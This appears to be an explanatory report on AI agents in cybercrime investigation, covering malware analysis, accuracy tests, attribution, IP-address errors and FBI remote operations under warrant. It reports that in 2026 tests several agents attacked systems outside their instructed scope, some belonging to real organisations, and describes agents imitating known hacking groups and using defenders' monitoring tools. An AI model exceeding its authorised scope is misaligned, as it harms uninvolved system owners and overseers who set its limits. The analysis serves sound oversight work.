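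The software compared phone records, camera footage, number plates and identity documents, and linked the gang to more than 120 offences, according to Digi24's *Bandă de români care furau din bancomate în Anglia*, a Romanian summary of an Observer article. It also translated the suspects' conversations from Romanian, including slang. The work took weeks instead of months, and chief constable Trevor Rodenhurst doubted he could have charged all nine men without AI.

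The force said that officers spent 80 per cent less time compiling profiles of suspects and 75 per cent less time drawing charts of criminal associations. It equated the software with 54 extra full-time officers. The figures don't measure accuracy, such as how many messages the software mistranslated or whether it linked the gang to somebody else's thefts. All nine men pleaded guilty, which suggests that the evidence was strong but also meant that no trial tested the translations.

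The saving described in "weeks" must apply to one part of the case, because the whole case took well over a year. The regional police unit that led the investigation reported on ROCU, the website of the regional organised crime units, that officers made the first arrests in December 2024, some of them at Luton Airport, and raided 18 addresses in Romania in July 2025. The last two men went to prison in March 2026. In its account, the unit credits "extensive work both here and overseas" and doesn't mention AI.

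The Home Office made a stronger claim about what appears to be the same case, saying that AI "instantly" translated data equal to half a million e-books, "leading to the arrest" of the gang. If the data came from phones seized during the first arrests, the translation cannot have led to those arrests, though it may have led to the later ones in Romania. The Home Office also said that translations must be accurate to stand up in court, and gave this as a reason for independent testing.

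Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* that five forces in the East Midlands are leaving the Nectar project after their regional unit decided not to continue its own pilot. The unit said it had assessed what the project would deliver, but would not discuss the details. Bedfordshire has spent £3.6 million, or about £67,000 for each of the 54 extra officers that the time saved is estimated to equal. That would be good value over several years if the estimate is right. But saved hours only amount to extra officers if staff can spend them on other police work, and some will go on checking the software's output.

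It isn't clear that any of this involved an agent. Translating messages and matching number plates are separate functions that an officer can start with a click. An agent could use both, but their errors would then affect its results.

### What an agent does with a malware sample

Malware analysis suits agents better than triage because an investigator can often check the result. If an agent decodes a scrambled string and gets a working internet address, the decoding was very probably right. It is harder to check whether an agent ranked a complaint correctly in a queue of hundreds of thousands.

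At Harrow Valley, the analyst starts with the ransomware file. Its author has probably packed it, which means compressing or encrypting the program inside a wrapper that restores it only when the file runs. An agent identifies the type of wrapper and chooses a tool to open it. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes how Google's agent tries common passwords, such as "infected", on locked archives. If the program was built with AutoIt, a scripting tool for Windows, the agent recovers the original script and reads that instead of the machine code around it. If an agent fails to unpack a sample, it may analyse only the wrapper and report that it found nothing harmful.

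The next step is static analysis, reading the code without running it. A disassembler may produce thousands of short functions with no meaningful names. The agent asks for a list, opens the functions that deal with encryption or network connections, and follows the links between them. In one of Google's examples, the agent worked through several layers of scrambling in a script and found that it read an identifying number from the victim's computer and could run new code straight from memory, which helps it avoid antivirus software that scans the disk. A large program may not fit into the model's input at once, so the agent has to choose what to read and may skip an important function.

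The agent can also run the sample in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that records the files a program changes and the connections it attempts. If nothing happens, the agent can try again with a different date or version of Windows. Many malicious programs check for a sandbox or wait for hours before doing anything, so a quiet run is weak evidence that a file is harmless. Investigators also need to check that the sample ran. Google's service has one option that runs an uploaded file and another that only passes its text to the model as background, so an investigator who picks the wrong one could receive a fluent report on a program that never ran.

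The next step is to extract addresses and keys. Malware needs the address of its control server, which its author usually scrambles. A common method is XOR, which combines each byte of data with a key and is easy to reverse once the analyst has the key. An agent should write and run a short program to do this, because a language model decoding a long string directly may get a character wrong. The analyst at Harrow Valley obtains the server's address and password at this stage. She is unlikely to find the key that unlocks the hospital's files, because competent ransomware gangs keep it on their own machines and even a perfect analysis of the sample would not reveal it.

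Finally, the agent compares the sample with known malware families. An identical file fingerprint confirms a match, but changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint, so the agent also looks for similar code and behaviour. Google's agent identified one sample as a loader for POISONPLUG, a remote-control program that China-linked groups commonly use. It drew on Google's existing records and worked out the infection sequence, in which a renamed legitimate program loaded a malicious file that then decrypted a hidden one. A match with a family does not identify the author, because offenders buy, steal and copy one another's code.

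Google researchers Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra describe four cases, which Google chose, and give no error rates. In three of them, the malware was already in Google's records or in public reports, so the agent was partly looking up the answer. The fourth, a Linux program that nobody had catalogued, should have been the hardest test, but Google's scanner had flagged it as malicious before the agent began its report. The researchers accept that some files will still need manual analysis and that attackers will find ways to subvert automated reasoning. They claim that the agent takes "seconds, rather than hours", but they don't time an analyst on the same four files.

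Police would also have to consider where the file goes. The hospital's sample might contain a ransom note naming the hospital, and offenders can watch public malware databases to see whether anyone has found their software. Google says its private scanning service keeps samples out of public view and doesn't use them to train external AI models.

### Tests of accuracy

In August 2025, Microsoft published precision and recall figures for Project Ire, a prototype agent that decides whether a program is malicious. The agent uses decompilers and other analysis tools, and records the evidence behind each finding so that an expert can check it.

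Microsoft first tested the agent on public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. Of the drivers it flagged as malicious, 98 per cent were malicious (its precision), and it caught 83 per cent of all the malicious drivers (its recall). The company then gave it nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. On these files, precision fell to 89 per cent and recall to 26 per cent, which means it missed about three in four malicious files. It also wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the harmless files.

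Those three rates together imply that slightly more than half of the difficult files were malicious, and that about half of the files the agent passed as harmless were malware. A cyber unit could use such an agent to find some malware quickly, but not to clear a suspicious file.

The 89 per cent precision would not carry over to a hospital's disks either, because most programs there are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 programs are malicious. With the same error rates, the agent would find 26 of them and wrongly flag 396 others, so only about 6 per cent of its flags would be right. Precision depends on how common malware is in the test files, so a vendor can raise it by testing on a collection with more malware.

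Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released a broader benchmark, CyberSOCEval, in September 2025. For its malware section, they gave language models records of sandbox runs and asked multiple-choice questions about what the samples had done. None of the models came close to a full score, and extra reasoning time helped them less than it does in mathematics or programming. The malware section tested one step in the analysis, since the models did not have to unpack or run anything themselves.

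Both tests are a year old, and both come from companies that build or sell this kind of technology. AI models have since become much better at technical security work, including the simulated intrusions that the UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026. An agent built on a newer model would probably miss less malware than Project Ire did. But attacking a network and recognising unfamiliar malware are different skills, so progress in one is only a rough guide to progress in the other. A police force could run its own test on files from closed cases, where its experts already know the answers, as long as the model could not have read about those files in training.

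### Did agentic AI speed up the DanaBot case?

DanaBot was a Russian malware service that infected more than 300,000 computers and caused over $50 million in damage. When the US Justice Department unsealed charges against 16 people in May 2025, VentureBeat wrote that agentic AI had played "a central role" in dismantling it and had turned "months of manual forensic analysis into a few weeks".

VentureBeat cites no source for this claim. The article quotes two executives of CrowdStrike, whose software it credits with much of the success, but neither makes the claim. Adam Meyers talks about raising the cost of crime for offenders, and George Kurtz about how quickly attackers now move. The article names CrowdStrike's Falcon platform and lists broad tasks such as infrastructure analysis and anomaly detection, but it gives no example of what the software found and no basis for the estimate of "months".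 Most of the article advises companies on buying such tools for their own security teams.

An agent could plausibly have helped map DanaBot's network, because the work takes many small searches, each based on earlier results. DanaBot used about 150 control servers a day, arranged in layers, and only a quarter of them appeared on VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files and addresses. But VentureBeat credits Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the telecoms company Lumen, with dissecting the network, and doesn't say that the team used an agent. DanaBot had also been active since 2018, seven years before the charges became public, so a saving of a few months would be small by comparison. Without an account from somebody who worked on the case, the claim is not usable evidence of what agents can do.

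### How small errors add up

A long analysis can fail even if every step is reliable. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to get from a malware sample to the customer who rented the control server, and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent. Over the forty rounds of the search at Harrow Valley, the chance of getting every round right would be 45 per cent. To finish ten steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, the agent would need to get each one right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

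This calculation assumes that each step depends on the one before, that failures are unrelated, and that mistakes go uncorrected. In practice, agents can correct some mistakes, for example by trying another key when a decoded address doesn't work. If agents corrected half of their errors, each step would be 99 per cent reliable and the ten-step analysis would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

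An agent can also repeat the same mistake. If it misreads a time zone in one log, it may misread it in every log, and may do so again if the analyst reruns it. Two matching reports from the same agent are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear. A different tool, or a person working from the original logs, would be a better check.

If the agent gets one digit of the control server's address wrong, its report may name the wrong customer and still look thorough. The analyst could catch the error in a few minutes by decoding the address herself before a prosecutor uses it in a subpoena.

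## Can an agent establish who was behind an attack?

Even when the analyst at Harrow Valley has the correct address of the control server, she still has to find out who used it. An agent can help by connecting incidents that share a server, a password or a payment address. In one experiment, an agent identified the real people behind two-thirds of a set of online profiles. But language models have often named the wrong hacking group in tests, and offenders can share, copy or forge much of the evidence.

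### Four links between an attack and a person

Attribution can mean any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence it needs | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Several incidents to one cluster | Shared servers, passwords, malware settings or payment addresses | A warning to other likely victims |
| A cluster to a known group | Tools, targets and habits that match the group's past attacks and few others | Advice on what the intruders may do next, or public naming of the group |
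| A group to a state | Intelligence on who employs, pays or directs its members | Sanctions or a diplomatic protest |
| An account or address to a person | Customer records, seized devices, messages or payments | A search of a home, an arrest or an indictment |

At Harrow Valley, the logs show that one intruder used both the hospital's network and the dentists' server, which is enough for the FBI to warn the radiology contractor's other customers. The ransomware's code suggests a group, and the exchange account points to the student in Leeds. Nothing so far suggests that a state was involved.

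Governments sometimes choose to name a group without naming the state it may be tied to. In July 2025 Singapore publicly blamed a group called UNC3886 for attacks on its critical infrastructure but did not name a country, although Western security companies believe the group has ties to one. *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* (Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa, 2026) interprets this as a way to show resolve and keep diplomatic options open. A group's ties to a state can also vary in strength. The FBI describes offenders who work through mixtures of government bodies, private companies and hackers-for-hire, so a group's members might be officials, contractors or criminals whom a government merely tolerates.

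Some mistaken links do more harm than others. Checking a needless warning may take a company an afternoon, so investigators can send one on fairly weak evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) puts precision above other measures because blaming the wrong group can waste resources and cause diplomatic conflict. An agent's single confidence score for "attribution" is therefore of little use to anyone deciding what to do next.

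### Why the evidence misleads people too

Different offenders often use the same tools. In November 2025 Singapore convicted three members of a criminal gang who had used PlugX, a remote-control program that suspected state-sponsored groups have also used. An analyst who relied on the program alone might have blamed a government. At Harrow Valley, an analyst can identify the software's developers from its code, but the developers rent the software out, so the code doesn't show which customer attacked the hospital.

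Servers are no more reliable as evidence, because intruders rent them briefly or hijack other people's. Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa also describe a global network of hijacked devices that attackers used for espionage and disruption. About 2,700 of the devices, including routers and baby monitors, were in Singapore. An investigator who traced an attack to one of those addresses would have found the device's owner rather than the attacker.

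Offenders can also plant a false flag, meaning evidence that points to somebody else. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the website, Wi-Fi and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony in February 2018. Security researchers found that it resembled North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware. Windows programs can contain a hidden header that records the tools used to build them. The header in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean group, which seemed an especially strong clue.

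Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared that header with the rest of the file. The header listed older programming tools than the ones that had produced the code, so somebody had copied it from a Lazarus program. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

An agent that searched a malware database for the header would have matched it to Lazarus within seconds. It could also have exposed the forgery, but only by checking whether the parts of the file were consistent with one another, as Kaspersky did. A more careful forger might have left no inconsistencies. Proving that the header was fake also did not prove that Russia had put it there.

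### What one indicator is worth

Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that group A carried out an attack. They then find an indicator that appears in 80 per cent of A's attacks and 10 per cent of other groups'. In 100 similar attacks, A would be responsible for 20, and 16 of those would show the indicator. So would 8 of the other 80. The chance that A is responsible is therefore 16 out of 24, or 67 per cent:

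(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.67

| How the agent treats the indicator | A's attacks that fit | Other groups' attacks that fit | Chance that A did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it once | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 67 per cent |
| Counts a repeat as a second, independent indicator | 12.8 of 20 | 0.8 of 80 | 94 per cent |
| Counts it once, but other groups copy it in 40 per cent of attacks | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 33 per cent |

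The mistake in the middle row is easy to make. An agent might read a security company's report about the indicator and then a news article based on that report. If it treats the article as separate confirmation, its answer rises to 94 per cent, although the article adds no evidence and the correct figure is still 67.

With copying, the indicator still raises the probability that A was responsible above the original 20 per cent, but A probably did not carry out this attack. The result also depends on the investigators' starting estimate. If they had started at 5 per cent, an uncopied indicator would have raised their estimate only to about 30 per cent. An agent that learned about hacking groups from public reports may start with too high an estimate for the groups that security companies write about most.

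AI could make it much more common for attackers to copy another group's methods. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to attack practice networks in the style of five known groups, including Lazarus and Sandworm, the Russian unit whose officers were charged over Olympic Destroyer. The researchers took each group's habits from its page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

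The agents broke into the simulated company network in all ten attempts. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques they used appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group they were imitating. In eight of the ten attacks, the agents also used the defenders' own monitoring software to control machines, although no group's profile had suggested it. An analyst might recognise such a pattern as typical of a particular AI model, but that would not identify the person using the model.

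The researchers conclude that AI undermines attribution based on attackers' techniques. Their evidence is suggestive, but they measured overlap with published profiles, not whether analysts named the wrong group. Many groups use the same techniques, so an attack that matches one profile may match several. Alias Robotics, the company behind the agents, has a commercial interest in showing that they work. The experiment also did not test other evidence, such as payments or intercepted messages, which is harder to copy from a public catalogue.

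### From an internet address to a front door

British police have searched innocent people's homes because of small mistakes with internet addresses. A provider may assign an IP address to one customer today and another tomorrow, so investigators need the address, the exact time and the time zone. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees how British authorities obtain such data, investigates the most serious errors. They include these:

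- Officers trying to identify someone who had shared indecent images of children over public Wi-Fi used the wrong time zone, as Lizzie Dearden reported in The Independent. Police then searched an innocent family's home.
- Officers investigating defamatory posts misread data files. They searched another innocent family's home and seized all its internet devices, according to IPCO's report for 2018.
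- A specialist requesting the details behind a 2018 upload selected 2019 by mistake. Police arrested the wrong customer, as described in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.
- Investigators in another child abuse case asked about four IP addresses and received the same customer's details for each. IPCO classified this as a misinterpretation involving a billing address.

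The four matching answers in the billing-address case shared one underlying error, so an agent that counted them as four independent pieces of evidence would have made the same mistake as in the 94 per cent example.

In 2017 IPCO found 24 serious errors. The Independent reported that some came from a single wrong digit in a phone number or IP address, and the Law Gazette noted that investigators had not looked for corroboration. Computer Weekly's *Innocent people arrested following surveillance blunders, IPCO reveals* put the number of wrongful arrests at 19, but according to the Bingham Centre's *serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, a more careful legal analysis, the 19 people had either been arrested or had their premises searched. The commissioner warned that such people may lose their jobs and have their children taken into care.

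IPCO investigated 29 possible serious errors in 2020, and all four that caused significant harm involved matching an IP address to a customer (Jacques, 2022, *Report published on use of covert powers*). In 2023 it investigated 11, and two errors were serious enough for the commissioner to inform the people affected. One was a wrongful arrest, but IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* does not give its cause. The figures can't show how much police improved, because the legal test for informing victims changed after the 2017 report.

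Agents could prevent some of these mistakes. Software can copy an address without mistyping it, convert times to a single time zone and reject a request with the wrong year. But an agent can repeat a misreading from case to case, as people sometimes do. After the public Wi-Fi mistake, a review of similar requests found a second case.

The same problem could arise in Leeds if the exchange recorded a sign-in at 00.40 Greenwich Mean Time in July, when British clocks are an hour ahead. An agent that treats this as British time will look up who had the IP address an hour before the sign-in, and may send police to a stranger's house. Even the correct lookup identifies only the customer who pays for the connection. Somebody else in the house may have used it, or an intruder may have hijacked the router.

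### Can models name the right group?

Tests of group attribution usually hide the group's name in a published report and ask a model to supply it. An early example, *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), used 50 reports from security companies. GPT-4 named the correct group in 52 per cent of them. In another 34 per cent, the researchers judged its answer plausible because it named a related group and the report lacked the detail needed to identify the group with certainty.

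In one case, GPT-4 mistook one Iranian group for another. An answer like that might be good enough for a warning about Iranian hackers, but not for sanctions on a particular group. Its worse mistakes included attributing an operation by APT41, a Chinese group, to the Russian group APT29, partly because APT29 had been active for a long time and carried out state-sponsored espionage, which is true of many groups.

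The models may also have seen some of the answers during training. GPT-4 scored 58 per cent (18 of 31) on reports from before its training data ended and 42 per cent (8 of 19) on later ones, but the gap could easily be chance. Two of the other four models did slightly better on the newer reports. *CTIArena* (2025), a later benchmark, notes that the 2024 test was also limited because the models had to answer from memory.

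*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger test, made from 100 reports. GPT-5 rewrote each report as a list of facts without the group's name, and people removed any remaining giveaways. GPT-5 then named the right group in 39 per cent of cases, the best score among the 12 models in the main comparison. With web search, which makes the test more like an agent's work, its score rose to 63 per cent. Its score without search is lower than GPT-4's on the smaller test, but the two tests used different reports, so the difference does not show that models got worse.

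Much of the improvement from searching may have come from finding published answers. The researchers reworded the reports to make this harder, but their example still includes the malware name TOUGHPROGRESS and internet domains that the group used. A search for either could lead to an article naming the group. Finding such an article would help an investigator whose case belongs to a known campaign, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a new one. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the descriptions.

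Both benchmarks take the security company's conclusion as the correct answer, so if the company was wrong, a model loses marks for identifying the real attacker. A test that relied on early reports about the Olympic attack might have rewarded models for answering "Lazarus". Some automated methods can also choose only from a fixed list of groups. According to the 2024 survey, such a method will assign a new group's attack to a group already on the list.

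Models can make mistakes even when the answer is in the text they are given. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on extracting basic facts from 350 real threat reports, including which group each report was about. The reports averaged 3,009 words, far longer than the passages in most earlier tests. Only about 76 per cent of the extracted items were correct. Reports often mention other groups for comparison, and the models confused them with the culprit. The models were also overconfident and gave different answers when asked the same question again.

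Newer models would probably do better on all three tests, but finding the evidence is still difficult. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can find signs of attack without being told what to look for. The best model passed on 5 of 13 types of attacker behaviour, and the other four models passed on none. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* contrasts this with models' strong results on prepared questions about security. A high score on a test that supplies a neat summary is therefore weak evidence that an agent could build the case from raw logs.

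### Finding the person behind an account

Agents have done better at identifying people from what they write online. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a language model to summarise each user's posts and remove names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify the person by searching the web.

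The agent correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person 25 times, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. In nearly all the other cases it declined to answer. Each profile cost one to four dollars. This could be valuable to police, who may find hundreds of nicknames on a criminal forum and have time to investigate only a few.

These users were unusually easy to identify, however, because they had published their real names, which the researchers then removed. Somebody selling stolen hospital records has more reason to hide. The models may also have memorised some forum posts in training. The researchers argue that memorisation can't explain all of their results, because models did better in related experiments when they spent more effort on reasoning.

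The experiment also used only accounts whose owners the agent could find. Suppose police run the same agent on 1,000 accounts, but only 100 of the owners have left enough public information to be identified. At roughly the same rates, the agent would identify 67 of those 100 correctly and name the wrong person for 7. If it also named someone for 7 per cent of the other 900 accounts, it would name another 63 innocent people. About half of the names it gave would then be wrong.

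Lermen and colleagues studied this problem in a separate experiment, using a language-model system to match Reddit profiles that belonged to the same user. They estimate that a cautious version could find 9 per cent of true matches, with 90 per cent of its matches correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But that accuracy would require almost no false matches, and the test contained only 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure such a low false-match rate. If the system wrongly matched one such account in 5,000, a search of a million accounts would yield 9 correct matches and about 200 false ones. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are unstable when matches are this rare.

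### Wider searches and weaker sourcing

The argument for using agents is that they can read far more than an analyst can. An analyst might compare the Harrow Valley malware with the ten cases she remembers best, while an agent could compare it with every closed case in the FBI's files. The agent could therefore find a link she had no time to look for, even if its judgement were no better than hers. Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about their agent, which took only minutes to follow clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise.

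An agent can make a weak link sound well established. Suppose it writes that "three sources connect the control server to the group". The sources might be a security company's blog post, a news article about the post and a government warning that cites the article. The sentence would be accurate in a narrow sense, but all three sources would depend on one company's observation.

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) sensibly divides attribution into smaller tasks, such as spotting reused servers, detecting false flags and weighing evidence. But it scores the weighing of evidence with BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. An agent could therefore score well on that task by using the expected phrases, even if it relied on the wrong log.

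Both arguments can be right, because finding a possible link and judging it are different tasks. If an agent reports that the same password opened two control servers, an analyst can check the relevant files in minutes. If it reports that a named group "likely" attacked the hospital, she first has to reconstruct the reasoning. Police could therefore let agents search widely for shared servers and payments, but should treat any attribution to a group or person as a lead.

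### An assessment that a reviewer could check

An agent investigating the Leeds account should set out competing explanations before it recommends one. Suppose it has found four pieces of evidence about the student:

| Evidence | If the student was the intruder | If he sold his identity papers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opened the exchange account with his passport | Expected | Expected |
| Somebody signed in to the account from his home connection | Expected | Unlikely |
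| Somebody moved the ransom while he was sitting an exam | Unlikely, unless he had help | Expected |
| The ransomware resembles a known group's | Possible | Possible |

The passport fits both explanations equally well, so it should not change the odds between them, even though it sounds incriminating. The sign-in and the exam support opposite explanations. A summary that listed only the passport, the sign-in and the ransomware would look like a strong case against him. The agent should also consider explanations that nobody has suggested yet, such as an intruder who stole the passport and hijacked the student's router. It should be able to answer "unknown".

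Each piece of evidence must be traceable to the original record. For the sign-in, the agent should include the exchange's log with its time zone, the provider's answer and the exact request that produced that answer. For a claim about the ransomware group, it should identify who first made the observation and mark later reports that repeat it. It should also list searches that found nothing, since the absence of other sign-ins from the student's home might matter as much as the one it found.

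The agent should state its confidence in each link separately. It might be 95 per cent confident that one intruder attacked both the hospital and the dentists, 60 per cent confident about the group and 35 per cent confident that the student was the intruder. Such numbers are useful only if police have tested them on closed cases. About 60 per cent of the claims that an agent rates at 60 per cent should turn out to be true. The models in Mezzi and colleagues' study failed this kind of check.

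From this assessment, the analyst would see that the case against the student depends heavily on one sign-in. Before British police applied to search his home, she could ask the provider to confirm the time zone and ask the exchange for a complete list of sign-ins.

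## What can go wrong when an agent acts on other people's systems?

An analyst can correct a wrong name in a report before anyone relies on it, but she may not get the chance to correct a command once an agent has sent it to somebody else's computer. The FBI already changes software on other people's computers to stop attacks, using commands that people have tested and a judge has approved. It hasn't said that an AI agent has run such an operation. But during tests in 2026, several agents attacked systems outside the scope of their instructions, including some that belonged to real organisations.

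### How the FBI removed PlugX

According to US court documents, one version of PlugX, the remote-control program that the Singapore gang used, came from Mustang Panda, a hacking group paid by the Chinese government. The group had infected thousands of Windows computers, and most of the owners didn't know. The French security company Sekoia.io found a way to send those computers a command that deleted the malware, and French police led an international operation to send it.

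The FBI dealt with the American machines. It first tested the commands with its French partners and determined that they removed PlugX without disturbing a computer's normal functions or collecting the owner's content. In August 2024 it applied to a federal court in Pennsylvania for warrants. Such an application includes an investigator's sworn statement describing the target machines and what the FBI wants to do to them. The warrants authorised the FBI to delete PlugX from computers in the United States, so an investigator who noticed a different virus would have needed further permission to remove it.

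The FBI obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks. The Justice Department announced the result that month, and the FBI notified owners through their internet providers. The Record reported that officials had been able to delay public disclosure since August, so some owners probably learned of the deletion months after it happened.

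The malware appears to have interacted with more than 45,000 American internet addresses since September 2023, according to a court filing described in NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers*. Because a single laptop can use dozens of addresses in 16 months, we can't use that figure to work out how many machines stayed infected, and a list of addresses is a poor guide to which machines to target.

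An FBI operation in April 2026 went further than deleting malware. The Justice Department said Russian military intelligence had hijacked routers in American homes and small offices and was using them to redirect internet traffic. The FBI sent the routers commands that reset the altered settings and collected evidence of the Russians' activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers*. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* pointed out that the owners didn't know about this beforehand. MeriTalk reported that they lived in more than 23 states and could undo the FBI's changes with the router's reset button. iTnews wrote of "thousands" of routers, but officials didn't give a number.

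### What a judge can authorise

American judges could once authorise searches only of property in their own district, with few exceptions. This caused trouble after the FBI seized Playpen, a child abuse site on the dark web, in February 2015. The FBI used malware to reveal the internet addresses of the site's visitors and hacked more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries with a single warrant, as The Hacker News (2016) reported from court filings.

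Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants. Since December 2016 it has let a judge authorise a remote search of computers outside her district if someone has used technology to conceal the computers' location, as Playpen's visitors did. A judge can also do this in an investigation of hacking that has damaged computers in at least five districts, as is usual with a large network of infected machines. Officers still need probable cause and must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, though a judge can let them do so later. They normally have at most 14 days to carry out a warrant, which probably explains why the PlugX operation needed nine warrants.

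The amendment gives an American judge no authority in other countries. But if a suspect has hidden a computer's location, nobody can be sure which country it is in until the search has begun.

Using a warrant to clean victims' machines is fairly new. FBI agents had debated the idea for several years before April 2021, when one asked a Houston judge for permission to enter hundreds of networks that Chinese hackers had broken into and block the hackers' access (The Star, *FBI muscles up against hackers with breaches going 'bananas'*, 2021).

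### The FBI's hacking programme and AI

The FBI's Computer Network Operations programme gives investigators tools to collect data remotely, conduct surveillance and disrupt offenders. The FBI reserves them for cases where traditional techniques won't achieve the required outcome. Its strategy says the tools may be "court-authorized or otherwise lawfully authorized", so some operations may rest on a legal basis other than a warrant. The strategy doesn't specify which operations.

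In March 2026 Todd Hemmen, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, called AI a "game changer" for remote access operations, the bureau's term for hacking, in answer to a reporter's question at a conference. Intelligibberish's *FBI Confirms Using AI for Hacking Operations* (2026), a secondary account that quotes him at greater length, reports him saying that AI can scan a target for weaknesses very efficiently and is useful at every stage of an operation. He also spoke of the speed of the FBI's "AI-enabled attacks", after deciding that "autonomous isn't the right word".

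The FBI then said that Hemmen had been discussing hypothetical uses, and 404 Media, which broke the story, changed its headline to *The FBI Discusses the Potential to Use AI to Hack Targets*. That correction is hard to reconcile with the bureau's AI inventory. FedScoop reported in July that the listed uses include enhancing "court-authorized offensive operations". An inventory entry may describe a tool that isn't working yet, so both statements could be true. Neither makes clear whether the tool only suggests a weakness to an operator or acts on it.

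### Which steps could an agent take over?

An agent could do some of the work at every stage of an operation like the removal of PlugX, as the table shows.

| Stage | What an agent could do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Find infected machines and estimate their location | Which machines to include in the application |
| Application | Draft the statement of facts | Whether to swear that it is true, and whether to grant the warrant |
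| Testing | Try the command on many versions of Windows | Whether the remaining risk to owners is acceptable |
| Execution | Send the approved command and check the result | When to start and stop, and whether to ask the judge for a new command |
| Notice | Match addresses to internet providers and draft letters | What to tell owners, and when |

Technical skill is becoming less of an obstacle to breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every test run they completed. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to do this, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.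 A police unit with a warrant for an offender's server could still find such a model useful.

An agent may be the wrong tool for cleaning malware off victims' machines. The FBI sent a tested command to thousands of computers infected with the same malware, and a fixed script can do that. An agent would be more attractive if every machine were different, because it could write a new command for each. But nobody would have tested those commands, and the judge who issued the warrant wouldn't have seen them. The more an agent improvises, the less its operators can predict from the warrant's limits what it will do.

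### Five ways to cause harm

Suppose a court lets the FBI remove the Harrow Valley ransomware from 400 other victims' machines, and the FBI gives the job to an agent. The agent works from internet addresses that investigators collected on Monday. By Thursday, providers have reassigned twelve of them to people who have nothing to do with the case, and the agent enters those people's computers. If it can only delete one specified file, it will find nothing to delete, but it will still have entered their computers without permission. If it has instructions to remove anything suspicious, it may delete a bookkeeping program it doesn't recognise.

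An agent can also damage the machine it was meant to act on. If ransomware restarts whenever the agent deletes its file, the agent might shut down the program that restarts it. On a hospital computer, that program might also control a scanner. The FBI's tests on PlugX were meant to rule out side effects like this. Owners who don't know about the operation can't warn anyone about the scanner beforehand, and may spend days looking for the fault afterwards. Some damage, such as the deletion of a patient record, can't be undone by a quick reset the way a router problem can.

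An agent can easily cross a border by accident. Investigators usually estimate a computer's location from its internet address, but a Canadian employee who connects through her company's network in Ohio will appear to be in Ohio. If the agent cleans her laptop in Toronto, it acts in Canada without Canadian consent. It could also use the control server's password to access a system in the Netherlands. The FBI needs the help of the Dutch police there and would have to explain why it had not waited for them.

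Even an operation that keeps to its targets can have effects abroad. In 2022 the FBI removed malware called Cyclops Blink from the devices that Russian military intelligence used to control a network of infected machines. According to the Justice Department, this cut the Russians off from thousands of victims' devices worldwide. Few victims would object to that, but a foreign government might well object if an agent damaged its systems. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that an out-of-control agent could set off an escalation that ends in military confrontation.

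The agent could also ruin another agency's case. For example, Dutch police might be secretly copying traffic on the control server to identify the gang's customers when the agent wipes the server. To prevent such conflicts, the FBI leads a task force in which more than 30 agencies coordinate their operations. An agent can't avoid disrupting a secret operation if it has no information about it, but giving the agent a list of every secret operation would create a serious security risk. It would be safer for a person with access to such a list to clear each target before the agent starts.

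Speed makes all of these mistakes worse. The PlugX operation lasted more than four months, so the FBI had to return to court eight times after the first warrant and had time to notice complaints. At one command per second, an agent or a script could have reached all 4,258 machines in 71 minutes. If the command had been faulty and the first owner had phoned after half an hour, it would already have run on 1,800 computers.

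### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

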